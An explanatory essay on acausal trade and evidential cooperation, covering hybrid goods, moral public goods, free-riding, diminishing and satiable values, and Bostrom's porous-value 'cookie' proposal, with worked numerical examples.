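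He also suggests that different goods may require different inputs. If paperclips need only metal and happy minds need only energy, a region with both could produce as much of each good as if it produced nothing else. Two rigid maximisers could then nearly double their value without producing any object that both of them value. The gain would be smaller if the paperclip maximiser could use energy to obtain more metal, because it would already be doing that by default.

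Cooper's hopes for compromise goods rest on the fact that values concerning complex minds require some of the same resources. In a simple model of how much this overlap could be worth, a share *s* of the resources for each value system's favourite good goes to something they all need, such as a complex mind and somewhere for it to live. The rest goes to features that only one of them cares about, such as wisdom or a particular kind of art. A hybrid with the features that all *N* value systems want needs the shared part only once, so it takes *s* + *N*(1 − *s*) times the resources of one favourite good. If the features don't interfere with one another, the hybrid is as good for each value system as its favourite good, and *h* = 1 / (*s* + *N*(1 − *s*)). The table gives the resulting multiplier, *N* × *h*.

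| Share of cost that all the value systems need | 2 value systems | 10 value systems | 100 value systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 per cent | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 |
| 90 per cent | 1.82 | 5.26 | 9.17 |
| 99 per cent | 1.98 | 9.17 | 50.3 |

The top row describes the paperclip and staple monarchs, whose products have no part in common. In the other rows, adding value systems always raises the multiplier, but it stays below 1/(1 − *s*) however many there are. Even if the shared part uses 90 per cent of the resources for each good, the gain stays below tenfold. For a hundred value systems to get a fiftyfold gain, the minds would have to take up about 99 per cent of the resources for each favourite good, so that all the distinctive features together need only about as much as one more mind.

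Some features might take even fewer resources to provide. Cooper expects some value systems to care about diversity within a universe and thinks providing it might require relatively little. Diversity is a property of everything the agents make taken together, so they could vary the details from place to place without giving up much of what others want from it.

Stein-Perlman and Cooper could both be right about the cases they have in mind, since paperclips and staples are not groups of complex minds. Happiness is harder to classify. Suppose the most efficient way to produce a unit of happiness is a tiny, simple mind that takes 1 unit of resources, while a mind capable of wisdom takes 1,000. If the wise mind also produces 1 unit of happiness, a happiness maximiser gets only a thousandth of what the same resources could have produced in simple minds. The two value systems then have almost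 nothing to gain from a hybrid, even though a happy and wise society sounds like an obvious compromise. But if the most intense happiness requires a mind as complex as wisdom does, most of the same resources can serve both value systems, and each could get nearly twice its default.

The disagreement therefore depends on what is best to make with a unit of resources under each value system, and how much of that is also valuable under the others. If the best products are mostly complex minds with compatible features, hybrids could be an important source of gains even for linear maximisers. If each value system has a different and highly specific best product, as *No Easy Eutopia* suggests for linear views, hybrids will mainly benefit agents with more flexible values.

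## Goods that many agents value a little

A hybrid good becomes harder to design as more value systems join. Agents avoid this difficulty if they all want the same thing, even if each wants something else much more. In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026), William MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor argue that such agents can all gain by switching from idiosyncratic goods, which only one or a few of them value, to consensus goods, which all of them value a little. MacAskill, Davidson and Taylor expect larger gains from this than from hybrid goods when many agents with linear values take part.

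A consensus good of this kind is called a moral public good. An ordinary public good, such as clean air, benefits people whether or not they helped pay for it. A moral public good works the same way, except that people want it for moral reasons and need not benefit personally. Examples include poverty relief in distant countries, animal welfare, art and scientific inquiry. If poverty falls, everyone who wanted it to fall gets what they wanted, including those who gave nothing.

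The economist Milton Friedman described the idea of a "moral public good" decades before Paul Christiano introduced the term in 2020. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Friedman wrote that the sight of poverty distressed him, and that "I am benefited equally whether I or someone else pays for its alleviation". People might therefore be willing to give only if everyone else did. He thought public pressure could get everyone to give in small communities, but that this was much harder in large, impersonal ones. Christiano was arguing against a libertarian argument by David Friedman, Milton's son, who, Forethought notes, had overlooked his father's point.

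### A million galaxies

In Forethought's simplest case, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill hers with simulations of herself or with "consensium", something everybody values, such as civilisations of happy, flourishing people. Each person values a galaxy of simulations of herself a thousand times as much as a galaxy of consensium, and places almost no value on simulations of other people. Everyone's values are linear in both goods.

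Each person gets 1 unit of utility from a galaxy of consensium. By default, everyone makes simulations, so each person gets 1,000 units from her own galaxy and nothing from the other 999,999. If they all switch to consensium, each gets 1 unit from every galaxy, or 1,000,000 units in total, a thousand times the default. A person who switched alone would get 1 unit instead of 1,000.

The surplus arises because a galaxy of consensium serves a million people, while a galaxy of simulations serves only one. It doesn't require anyone to become more productive or find a clever design.

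In general, let *m* be the value of a unit of the consensus good to an agent, as a fraction of the value of a unit of her favourite idiosyncratic good. If *N* agents with equal resources all switch, each multiplies her utility by

*N* × *m*.

This has the same form as the multiplier for hybrid goods, *N* × *h*, but *m* need not fall as *N* rises. When another person joins, consensium itself doesn't change, and there is one more galaxy of it. The gain therefore keeps growing with the number of participants, as long as the newcomers also value consensium. If *m* is one in a thousand, a thousand people would break even and two thousand would double their utility.

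For this trade to work, the agents need both a shared goal and goals of their own. If they cared only about consensium, the good they all value, they would make it without any trade, and if they had no goal in common, they would have no shared good to switch to making.

### Ten billion people with a budget

Forethought also works through a model in which people buy ordinary comforts as well. Ten billion people share $100 trillion, and every good costs $1 a unit. Each person's utility is

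*u* = √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*,

where *x* is her spending on basics such as food and shelter, *y* is her spending on simulations of herself, and *g* is everybody's combined spending on consensium. Basics have diminishing returns, while the other two goods are linear. A dollar of simulations is worth 5 billion times as much to her as a dollar of consensium.

She does best to spend each dollar where it adds the most value. The next dollar of basics adds 1/(2√*x*), which starts high and falls to 0.025 once she has spent $400. After that, simulations add more per dollar. She never buys consensium on her own, because a dollar of it adds only 5 × 10⁻¹². Someone acting alone therefore spends $400 on basics and the rest on simulations, whether she has her equal share, $10,000, or rules the world and has all $100 trillion.

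If all ten billion people coordinate, each dollar that one person gives to consensium comes with a dollar from each of the others. Her decision to give a dollar now adds 10 billion × 5 × 10⁻¹², or 0.05, which is twice what a dollar of simulations adds. She therefore stops buying simulations and cuts her spending on basics to $100, because beyond that point another dollar of basics adds less than 0.05.

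| Who decides | Basics | Simulations of oneself | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person with all the resources | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people, each acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Coordination changes spending dramatically but does not quite double a person's utility. With an equal share and no coordination, she gets 20 units from basics and 240 from simulations, or 260 in all. With coordination, she gets 10 from basics and 495 from consensium, or 505. People with linear values switch completely as soon as one good is even slightly better than another, so the amount of money that moves is a poor guide to how much anyone gains. In this model *N* × *m* is only 2. If people valued simulations a thousand times as much as consensium instead of 5 billion times, the same ten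 billion people could make their spending beyond basics about ten million times as valuable by coordinating.

The size of the gain therefore depends heavily on *m*, which nobody has measured. The original paper tentatively finds it quite plausible that people value idiosyncratic goods a few thousand or a few million times as much as consensus goods, and somewhat plausible that the ratio is a few billion. A follow-up, Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, is more sceptical of ratios far above a million. A preference that weak may be psychologically indistinguishable from no preference, and an agent who cares so little about a good could probably find a better deal with a smaller group.

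### Matching a dollar across the multiverse

The ten billion people need a way to act together. Forethought argues that ECL could provide one for agents who have no contact. For example, an agent might be deciding where to spend a dollar, knowing that agents elsewhere reason much as she does.

If she spends the dollar on simulations of herself, she gets evidence that the others spend theirs on simulations of *themselves*. A sufficiently large multiverse may contain exact copies of her, and she may value their simulations because they simulate the same person. Everyone else's simulations are worthless to her, so only her copies' spending can add to the value she gets from her own.

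If she spends it on consensium instead, she gets evidence that the others also shift a dollar to consensium. She values consensium wherever it exists and whoever makes it, so every correlated agent who shares her concern for it now matches her dollar. How much better this is depends on the ratio

(correlated agents who share her consensus values) / (correlated agents who share her idiosyncratic values).

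This ratio takes the place of *N* in the earlier formula. Switching pays when the ratio multiplied by *m* is greater than 1.

Suppose there are ten exact copies of her, counting herself, and a trillion other agents who value consensium, and that all their decisions match hers perfectly. She values a dollar of simulations a million times as much as a dollar of consensium. If she spends a dollar on simulations, she and her copies spend $10 on them in total, which she values as much as $10 million of consensium. If she spends it on consensium instead, all the agents together spend about $1 trillion on it. By her values, spending the dollar on consensium is therefore 100,000 times better.

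This advantage depends on how much rarer her idiosyncratic values are than her consensus values, so a larger multiverse would not by itself increase it. If the multiverse were twice as large and otherwise similar, it would contain twenty copies of her and two trillion of the other agents, and the ratio between them would stay the same. Forethought suggests that the ratio could exceed 10³⁰, because the number of possible human genomes is astronomical, people with the same genome can lead different lives, and other kinds of mind may exist.

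The ratio is largest for strictly selfish people, who care only about their own consumption and not about that of an exact copy. Nobody else shares such a person's idiosyncratic values, so only her own dollar counts on the selfish side.

Oesterheld had reached a similar conclusion in 2017 using a compromise utility function, which is a weighted sum of the agents' utility functions. Each agent's private concerns get only a small weight in the sum, and a single use of resources can seldom satisfy many of them at once. A shared concern gets weight from everyone who holds it, so an agent who maximises the sum will tend to move resources towards shared concerns.

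### Weak correlation

Real agents' decisions would not match perfectly. The correlation between two agents is how much more likely one is to switch if the other does than if the other doesn't, and the ratio should weight each agent by its correlation with the decision-maker. If that correlation is only 1 per cent for the trillion agents in the example, her dollar for consensium brings an expected $10 billion instead of $1 trillion, which is still a thousand times better than simulations. Switching would stop being worthwhile only if the correlation fell below about one in 100,000.

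Large numbers of agents can make up for weak correlation, but only if the correlation falls more slowly than the numbers rise. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden counts the agents who share a value, weighted by their power, and multiplies the total by their average correlation with the decision-maker. In his example, people have a complex, human-specific vision of a good future and a simple concern about suffering. Many more aliens may share the concern than the vision. If ten times as many do, but they correlate half as strongly on average, reducing suffering becomes five times as valuable relative to pursuing the vision.

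The argument is weaker if agents with different values correlate only weakly, a possibility that DiGiovanni's model raises. Forethought's writers disagree about how closely values and decision procedures are linked. In the extreme case, an agent correlates only with her copies. They share both her consensus and her idiosyncratic values, so the ratio is 1 and she has no reason to switch.

Finnveden's own guess is much less pessimistic. He thinks his decisions give at least a tenth as much evidence about people who don't share his values as about people who do. A tenfold reduction would make little difference to a ratio of a trillion, let alone 10³⁰. But his estimate concerns people whose circumstances and arguments resemble his own, such as those who want to reduce suffering and those who want to create good lives. It is a weaker guide to minds that evolved under other conditions, which account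 for much of the hoped-for variety.

### Free-riders and dictators

On Earth, free-riding is the main obstacle to paying for moral public goods, and governments deal with it by taxing everybody, including people who don't want the good. Each galaxy owner has the same incentive to free-ride, since she would most like everyone else to make consensium while she goes on making simulations.

Voluntary agreements to fund these goods can fail even when everyone would gain from them. Forethought models an assurance contract, under which people pay only if enough others sign. In one example, 1,000 people value consensium 1 per cent as much as simulations, and each signatory must pay $1 if at least 900 sign. The contract would give everyone $9 worth of value, but each person knows that it may succeed without her, in which case signing would just cost her a dollar. In the equilibrium Forethought calculates,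 each person signs with a probability of about 89.5 per cent, and the contract goes ahead only about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value consensium a hundred-thousandth as much as simulations, each would gain $900 for $1, but the chance of success is just 0.001 per cent.

A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs removes the temptation to rely on others, but a single refusal blocks it. People might also change their values so that they no longer care about the good, hoping that others will provide it without asking them to contribute.

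In ECL, an agent cannot expect to keep her dollar while the agents who reason like her give theirs, because her choosing simulations is evidence that they do too. The same applies if she changes her values to avoid paying, since she should expect correlated agents to change theirs too. Some agents will still benefit without contributing, because they reject this kind of reasoning or do not correlate with anyone who accepts it. They don't undermine the case for giving, because the ratio already excludes their dollars.

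This answer applies only to the correlational form of acausal trade. The reciprocal form relies on conditional help, but nobody can withhold consensium from agents that refuse to contribute. An agent that predicts the others will contribute regardless has the usual reason to free-ride.

Concentrated power also matters less in ECL. In the ten-billion-person model, a lone ruler buys no consensium because nobody is left to match her spending. If she accepts ECL, correlated agents in other regions can match her spending, so she faces much the same choice as any of her subjects would. ECL still requires enough powerful participants, but unlike ordinary trade, it does not require them to be in the same place.

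### When a smaller coalition does better

Most goods fall between wholly private ones, such as simulations of oneself, and universal ones, which every mind values. Examples include societies that share one's nationality or culture, societies of human-like minds, and experiences that a widely held ethical theory recommends. An agent can join a coalition to promote goods anywhere in this range, but a wider coalition is not always better for her.

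Forethought gives the example of a nationalist in a world of 10 billion people, a tenth of whom belong to her nation and share her loyalties. A unit of resources spent on simulations of herself gives her 1 unit of utility. The table shows how much utility she gets from each good per unit she contributes, if everyone who values that good contributes equally.

| Good | People who value it | Her utility per unit | Her utility with everyone contributing |
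|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations of herself | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Benefits to her nation | 1 billion | 0.01 | 10 million |
| Consensium | 10 billion | 0.0001 | 1 million |

She does ten times better with her fellow nationalists than with all of humanity. In general, an agent prefers the smaller coalition if its size times the value she places on its good exceeds the same product for the larger one.

Agents who switch from private goods to shared ones can therefore stop well short of the most universal good. The nationalist stops at her nation because she values national benefits a hundred times as much as consensium, and more than one in a hundred of her potential partners shares her loyalty. Under ECL, the second condition would probably not hold. Her nation exists only where history has gone much as it did on Earth, so its supporters are likely to be a tiny fraction of the correlated agents who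 value consensium. If they are fewer than one in a hundred, she does better with the wider coalition, unless her fellow nationalists correlate with her much more strongly than the others do.

*The value of moral diversity* gives a second example, which is supposed to show that adding people makes small coalitions more attractive. Ten people from ten different nations each value national glory 80 per cent as much as copies of themselves, and hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible) 11 per cent as much. They prefer to cooperate on hedonium, which gives each of them 10 × 0.11, or 1.1. Forethought says that with twenty people, two from each nation, each would rather cooperate with their one compatriot on national glory.

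The arithmetic does not support this. National glory would give each person 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, while hedonium would give each person 20 × 0.11 = 2.2. A pair could do better by leaving the larger group only if the other eighteen kept making hedonium. That is free-riding by two people instead of one, and if all the pairs reason alike, none can count on the others to continue. Doubling every nation doubles the returns to both coalitions, so it gives nobody a reason to prefer the smaller one. The nationalist's case does not have this flaw, because her national coalition offers more even if everyone else forms one too.

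### People who don't respond to a better price

Coordination works by making the consensus good cheaper. In the ten-billion-person model, a person who gives up $1 gets $10 billion of consensium, a discount of 99.99999999 per cent. But some people may not buy more of a good when its price falls.

Forethought points out that people rarely give a larger share of their income when they learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they had thought. They behave as if they had set aside fixed fractions of their budget for themselves and for good causes. Economists represent this pattern with a Cobb-Douglas utility function. For example, someone who maximises *x*^0.9 × *g*^0.1 spends 90 per cent of her money on *x* and 10 per cent on *g*, whatever either costs. A person might behave this way if a selfish part and an altruistic part of her bargained over her budget.

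How much this weakens the argument depends on what *g* stands for. In Forethought's bargaining version, *g* is the person's own spending on good causes. She then values her own giving rather than the total amount of good, so other people's giving adds nothing to her utility and she gains nothing from coordinating with them.

If *g* is everybody's combined spending, coordination still helps. Take a million people who all have this utility function and equal budgets. Without coordination, each relies on the others and gives only about one nine-millionth of her budget. If they coordinate, each gives 10 per cent, and everyone's utility rises to about 3.6 times what it was, even though each has a tenth less to spend on herself. In a larger coalition, they would still give 10 per cent each, but they would benefit from the additional members' contributions.

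Finnveden describes something similar about himself. He suspects that learning how large the future could be has already made him about as unselfish as any abstract argument can, so ECL can't make him much more so. If most people are like this, an enormous ratio would change their behaviour much less than the linear model predicts.

### Shared goods that are worth little or nothing

Agents who cooperate on a consensus good gain by their own values, but others may think the good worthless or harmful. Forethought mentions sadism and nothingness as possible shared goals. In less exotic cases, a large coalition might punish wrongdoers excessively or leave vast regions of space as nature reserves. Someone who saw no value in either might have preferred the coalition's members to spend their resources on personal consumption, which would at least have benefited them. For that person, the cooperation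 makes the outcome worse than the no-trade default.

Forethought does not expect losses of this kind to outweigh the gains, because most people's values are not directly opposed. But a good can be popular without being the best use of resources. If only humans cooperate, they may favour societies of human-like minds, even if other minds could have more joy or freedom for the same resources.

ECL could correct some of this bias, because a good that also appeals to aliens with very different bodies and histories is less likely to reflect a human peculiarity. But the civilisations capable of ECL might share a bias too. They may all value survival, growth and knowledge because these helped them become advanced, whether or not these goods are valuable in themselves.

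### How little an agent needs to care

Suppose three people in the million-galaxy case value consensium a tenth, a thousandth and a hundred-thousandth as much as their own simulations. By default, all three fill their galaxies with simulations. If they can count on everyone switching together, all three prefer consensium, and they end up with 100,000, 1,000 and 10 times their default utility, respectively. They all use their galaxies in the same way, even though the first gains far more than the third.

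A mostly selfish agent can therefore be as useful a partner as a fairly altruistic one. She funds the shared good because doing so serves her existing values better, so she doesn't have to become less selfish. But she must care about the good wherever it exists, so a slight wish to see less poverty in her own neighbourhood would not be enough.

In an ordinary coalition of a million people, a concern weaker than one part in a million does not justify switching. If the ratio in ECL really were 10³⁰, almost any concern would be strong enough, and the harder question would be whether people have such faint preferences at all. An agent with no shared concerns gains nothing when others switch, so a compromise that moves resources from private concerns to universal ones leaves her worse off, as Oesterheld recognises.

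## Diminishing returns and values that can be satisfied

Many people want a certain amount of something and care little or not at all about getting more. Values are satiable if a limited amount of resources can satisfy them completely. An agent with satiable values may seem a poor partner for acausal trade, because if she can get everything she wants at home, nobody elsewhere has anything to offer her, so she has no reason to help them.

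Oesterheld's example of the suffering reducer and the art lover suggests otherwise. Both had run into diminishing returns at home, so the suffering reducer could add only 1 unit to her own utility there but 100 units for agents elsewhere. Oesterheld's rule of thumb for such cases is to help other agents whenever they gain much more than you give up.

But the suffering reducer isn't easy to satisfy. She may care about the last case of suffering as much as the first. She has only run out of suffering that she can easily relieve in her own region, while the art lover's region still has plenty. If the art lover's region had as little suffering as hers, the art lover could do almost nothing for her. The exchange works because returns diminish separately in each region. For satiable values too, the gains from trade depend almost entirely on whether returns diminish within each region or in the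 total across all regions.

### Returns that diminish in the total

The following examples are invented. Two agents each control a region with 100 units of resources. In both regions, a unit makes either one garden or one library. One agent values only gardens and the other values only libraries, regardless of which region they are in.

Suppose the garden lover's utility is the square root of the total number of gardens in both regions. By default she makes 100 gardens and has a utility of 10. If she spends *s* units on libraries and the library lover spends *t* units on gardens, her utility becomes

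√(100 − *s* + *t*).

This is higher than 10 only if *t* is greater than *s*, and in that case there are fewer libraries than before. If they exchange equal amounts, neither is better or worse off. The square root changes how much she values each extra garden, but she still prefers more gardens to fewer, so the two agents are in the same position as the paperclip queen and the staple king. It wouldn't help if her returns diminished steeply and his not at all, since every extra garden would still mean one library fewer.

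Diminishing returns to the total therefore create no gains from trade by themselves, at least when outcomes are certain. Under uncertainty, a risk-averse agent might offer another agent something in return for taking on some of the risk.

### Returns that diminish within each region

Now suppose the garden lover values an outcome by taking the square root of the number of gardens in each region and adding the results. She would rather have 50 gardens in each of two regions than 100 in one. The library lover feels the same way about libraries.

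By default, each agent has 100 of its favoured good at home and none in the other region, for a utility of 10. The hundredth garden at home adds only 0.05 to the garden lover's utility, while the first garden in the other region would add 1. If each agent spends one unit on the other's good, each loses 0.05 and gains 1. They do best if each splits its region evenly between the two goods, which gives each agent a utility of √50 + √50, or about 14.1.

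The gains grow with the number of value systems. Suppose *N* value systems control equal numbers of equally productive regions, and each agent's utility from a region is the amount of her good there raised to the power *a*. If *a* is 1, her values are linear, and if *a* is ½, she takes the square root. When every region divides its resources evenly among all the goods, each agent's utility is

*N*^(1 − *a*)

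times what it was by default.

| Power *a* | 2 value systems | 10 value systems | 100 value systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.26 | 1.58 |
| 0.5 (square root) | 1.41 | 3.16 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1.87 | 7.94 | 63.1 |

These gains can arise without a hybrid good, shared concern or differences in productivity, but they require returns to diminish fairly steeply. If *a* is 0.9, even a hundred value systems gain only 58 per cent.

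The gain also depends on each region being lopsided by default. Suppose instead that each of the two regions contains both a garden lover and a library lover, with 50 units each. Each region then has 50 gardens and 50 libraries without acausal trade, and all four agents already have a utility of 14.1. So if most civilisations contain people with many different values who share power, much of this gain will exist by default.

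#### A partner with linear values

Agents with linear values can also gain from this kind of trade. Suppose the library lover counts every library equally, while the garden lover still takes the square root in each region. Without trade, their utilities are 100 and 10. If the garden lover spends 50 of her units on libraries and the library lover spends 20 of his on gardens, his utility rises to 130 and hers to √50 + √20, or about 11.5. She gives up 50 units and receives only 20, but she is better off because the first 20 gardens in his region are worth more to her than the last 50 in her own.

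They could do slightly better. If the 70 gardens were split evenly, with 35 in each region, her utility would rise to 11.8 and he would keep his 130 libraries. How they share the gain depends on bargaining. With 25 gardens in each region, she is no better off than by default and he has 150 libraries. With 50 in each, he is back to his default of 100 libraries and her utility is 14.1.

An agent whose returns diminish within each region therefore has much to offer a linear agent, since she will give up many units at home for a few elsewhere. In its work on moral public goods, Forethought also expects people with diminishing returns to trade away most of their resources to people with linear values, but mainly because of risk. People with diminishing returns would be less willing than those with linear values to exchange secure resources near Earth for more distant ones that someone else might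 already occupy.

### Wants that have a limit

Some wants have a limit. Suppose an agent has 100 units of resources and wants one memorial in every region. Each memorial takes one unit, and a second one in the same region is worth nothing to her. Without trade, she builds one at home and has no use for the other 99 units.

Her neighbour in the example is the linear library lover. If he builds a memorial in his region, she can turn her 99 spare units into libraries without giving up anything she values. He gives up one library at home and gains 99 in her region, so he has 198 in total instead of 100. She has memorials in two regions instead of one.

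An agent can be very easy to satisfy in each region and still have a lot to gain, because many regions don't yet contain what it wants. Suppose a hundred agents each control a region of 100 units, and each wants a different one-unit structure built in every region. By default, each agent would get its structure only in its own region. If every agent built all hundred structures, each would get its structure in all hundred regions and be completely satisfied.

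A satiable partner is even more useful if her region is rich, because with a billion units she would have almost a billion to spare. *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, an online essay, suggests that a superintelligence descended from humanity might use some of this universe's resources to search for much bigger or richer universes that it could influence. An easily satisfied agent in a vast universe would be a nearly ideal trading partner for a linear agent in a small one.

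#### One memorial is enough

The result is very different if the agent wants only one memorial in total, wherever it is. Once she builds it at home, nothing that happens in other regions can make things better by her values. She could give away her other 99 units without losing anything she values, but she has no motive to do so. The claim that satiable values have little to offer or receive is correct about her. In a large multiverse she may not need to build the memorial, since somebody else has probably built one already.

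An agent who wants more in total than she can make bargains like a linear agent. If she wants 1,000 gardens in total and can make only 100, each further garden is worth as much to her as the last until she reaches 1,000, so a simple swap with the library lover gains her nothing.

Some limited wants can't be satisfied in the agent's own universe, however rich the agent is. Stein-Perlman mentions people who might want a whole small universe to be used in a particular way. Someone who lives in a large universe can't provide this herself, so she might trade away a great deal to get it. One such universe would be enough to satisfy her.

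#### Few resources are really spare

The memorial builder could offer 99 units for one because she wanted nothing else, but most people have several kinds of wants. *Convergence and Compromise* points out that someone who becomes extremely rich will first satisfy the wants whose returns diminish quickly, then spend nearly all their wealth on those whose returns diminish most slowly. The latter need not be altruistic. A person might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or collect galaxies for their own sake. The paper also notes that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, only around 6 per cent of what their combined wealth would earn at a 5 per cent return.

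If the memorial builder has even one linear want, she loses utility by giving away her leftover units. Suppose she also gets a utility of 1 from each garden, and 1,000 from each region that has a memorial. By default she has one memorial and 99 gardens, for a utility of 1,099. She would still give up all 99 gardens for a second memorial, since this would raise her utility to 2,000. But if a memorial were worth only 50 to her, she would give up at most 50 gardens for it.

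Satiable private wants can also reduce the gains from trade over consensus goods. Suppose a thousand people have 100 units each, and each person gets 0.01 units of utility from every unit that anyone spends on a consensus good. If their private wants are linear, with each unit worth 1, everyone spends everything privately by default and has a utility of 100. If they all agree to spend everything on the consensus good instead, each has a utility of 1,000. Now suppose each person wants only one unit for herself, as in a utility function that Forethought considers. By default, she keeps that unit and spends the other 99 on the consensus good, because they have no private value to her. Everyone then has a utility of 991, which rises to 1,000 if they all agree to give up their last private unit. Trade therefore adds less than 1 per cent to each person's utility, compared with a tenfold increase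 when private wants are linear.

### Why returns to a vast total are nearly linear

The garden lover who cared about the total had only 100 gardens by default. In a large multiverse, far more might exist whatever she did. Suppose there are a trillion. Her utility is still the square root of the total, so another garden adds only half a millionth of a unit. But the next hundred gardens each add almost exactly the same amount. The hundredth adds less than the first by only about one part in 20 billion.

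This happens with any smooth curve. If *T* is the amount that exists anyway and *x* is the amount an agent can add, then

*f*(*T* + *x*) ≈ *f*(*T*) + *f*′(*T*) × *x*,

where *f*′(*T*) is the slope of the curve at *T*. When *x* is tiny compared with *T*, the slope hardly changes between *T* and *T* + *x*, so the agent's utility rises in a nearly straight line.

Forethought's essay series *Better Futures*, which includes *No Easy Eutopia*, applies this to views on which the value of the whole universe has an upper limit. If there are a huge number of other civilisations, everything humanity could do would change the total only slightly. In practice, people who hold such a view would then care about each extra galaxy almost as much as the one before, which makes them little easier to satisfy than total utilitarians.

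A flat curve doesn't make an agent less willing to trade. If gardens and libraries both fall to a billionth of their former value to her, she will still exchange one for the other at the same rate. The low slope matters only if she also cares about something whose value hasn't fallen, in which case she will shift her efforts towards that. But with a strict limit, the slope is exactly zero once the total passes the limit, so the agent who wanted a single memorial would give up nothing for a second one.

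#### Populations that exist anyway

Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove a result of this kind for theories about the value of populations. On variable value views, adding people can make the world better, but each additional life matters less as the population grows. The paper considers a choice between two populations when a third, the background population, exists either way. If the background population is large enough, variable value views agree with an additive theory whenever that theory prefers one of the two options. The same is true of average utilitarianism.

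The additive theory in question is not quite total utilitarianism. It scores each person as

(the person's welfare) − (the average welfare of the background population),

and adds up the scores. Someone who holds a variable value view in a large universe would therefore value a new happy society in proportion to its size, but only if its members were better off than the background average.

The required size of the background population depends on the options and the exact form of the view. Tarsney and Thomas give a threshold for average utilitarianism and show that no single threshold covers all variable value views. They argue that the real background population is much larger than the present human population, since it includes past people and animals and perhaps distant aliens.

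Some views, such as geometric rank-discounted utilitarianism, never become additive. This view ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each person less weight than the one before. With a large background population, it comes to give absolute priority to the worse off, so a tiny benefit to one of them can outweigh enormous benefits to people only slightly better off.

#### Many agents deciding at once

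These results apply to changes that are small compared with what exists anyway. In ECL, an agent's decision is also evidence about what many other agents will do, so the relevant change may not be small. If correlated agents together would increase the number of gardens by 1 per cent, the slope of the square-root curve falls by about half a per cent, and the garden lover can still treat her values as linear, but if they would double the number, the slope falls by 29 per cent. How close a value system is to linear therefore depends partly on how much of the multiverse the correlated agents control.

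Linear agents can also face diminishing returns. Forethought notes that a classical utilitarian would trade acausally with the most valuable partners first and with worse ones later. Each additional unit of resources might then achieve less than the one before, even though every happy life still counted equally. Forethought leaves open how strong this effect would be.

#### Limits on what one civilisation contributes

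People who want their values to be satiable in practice could limit the value of the difference that one civilisation makes to the universe, rather than the value of the universe as a whole. Forethought compares such a civilisation to a bubble rising from the ocean floor. On these views, what matters is what happens inside the bubble, regardless of how many others there are. If the limit is low enough, a civilisation might come close to reaching it.

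If an agent applies such a limit to every civilisation and cares about all of them, her returns diminish separately in each region, so she can gain in the same way as the garden lover with her two square roots. But if she cares only about the difference her own civilisation makes, nothing other regions do can benefit her.

Forethought finds views of this kind hard to defend because they can rank one option above another even when the second is at least as likely to reach any given level of value for the universe, and more likely to reach some levels. People may still hold such views, and trade depends on the values agents actually have.

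An agent may be difficult to satisfy even if her values limit how much good things can be worth. Forethought distinguishes between views that subtract bad things from good ones and then apply the limit, and views that apply it to good and bad things separately. On the second kind of view, once a civilisation has almost reached the limit for good things, more of them can barely compensate for any bad ones. In Forethought's model, a future could lose half of its possible value if as little as one part in 10²² of its resources went to bad things. An agent with such values might have all the happiness and art she wanted and still gain a great deal if others prevented small amounts of suffering.

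### Porous values

Wishes for something small in every region may be common, and fulfilling them would take few resources. In a comment quoted in *Universes can specialize*, Emery Cooper expects "porous and situational values" to be a significant part of acausal trade when measured by value, though not by resources.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the first of these terms in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014). A porous value concerns a large volume of space, but satisfying it as fully as possible in each part of that volume takes very little, which leaves plenty of room for other things. The memorial builder's wish is one example. Bostrom's is a wish for at least one "cookie" in every Hubble volume, a region about the size of the observable universe. A cookie is some small structure that an advanced civilisation could make with very few resources, such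 as a particular one-megabyte file.

Cooper's comment doesn't define "situational". The word may refer to values that depend on an agent's circumstances, such as wanting any civilisation in a certain predicament to receive a certain kind of help.

Acausal trade can produce large gains in value while changing how only a small share of resources is used. Suppose a thousand value systems each control a thousandth of the regions, and each wants a different structure built in every region. Each structure takes one unit of resources, and every region has a million units. Without trade, each value system gets its structure in only one region out of a thousand. If every region builds all thousand structures, each value system gets its structure everywhere, a thousandfold gain. The structures use only a thousandth of all resources and leave the rest for other purposes, so the trade would barely change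 how civilisations use their galaxies overall.

#### Buying influence with cookies

Bostrom was looking for a fallback in case people built a superintelligent AI without managing to give it the values they intended. If the AI had a porous value, such as wanting cookies to exist, AIs elsewhere could make cookies in return for some influence over what it did, and a few of those AIs might want to help humans.

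He combines the two kinds of value in a formula which, apart from a tiny extra term, reads

*U* = *U*₁ × (1 + *γU*₂).

Here *U*₁ is the AI's main goal, *U*₂ is a porous value between 0 and 1, and *γ* sets how much the porous value matters. In Bostrom's example, the AI's main goal is to make paperclips, it controls 100 billion galaxies, *U*₂ is the fraction of distant AIs that make a cookie, and *γ* is 0.1. He calculates that the AI would give up as many as a billion galaxies to persuade another 1 per cent of distant AIs to make a cookie. A thousand galaxies would still go to humans even if these distant AIs captured only 1 per cent of the surplus, only 1 per cent of them had any human-friendly values, and those values had only 1 per cent of the influence over their decisions.

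The formula gives a tenth of these figures. Raising *U*₂ from 0 to 0.01 multiplies *U* by 1.001, which is worth about 100 million galaxies to the AI, and humans would receive about 100 galaxies. That is still a very large return on some small files. It also illustrates Bostrom's broader point that even a weak motivation can achieve a lot when the values it serves are satiable, as many human values are. He does not count utilitarianism as satiable, since it is linear in the number of happy minds.

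#### How the wish is worded

Whether anyone gains from a porous value depends on exactly what it requires. Suppose *U*₂ were the fraction of all Hubble volumes that contain a cookie. If only one volume in 10²⁰⁰ contained a civilisation able to make one, those civilisations together could raise *U*₂ by at most 10⁻²⁰⁰, and the AI would give up almost nothing for their help. Defining *U*₂ as the fraction of AIs that make a cookie avoids this problem, but then an AI could gain more influence by making copies of itself. Bostrom suggests counting only AIs that arose independently.

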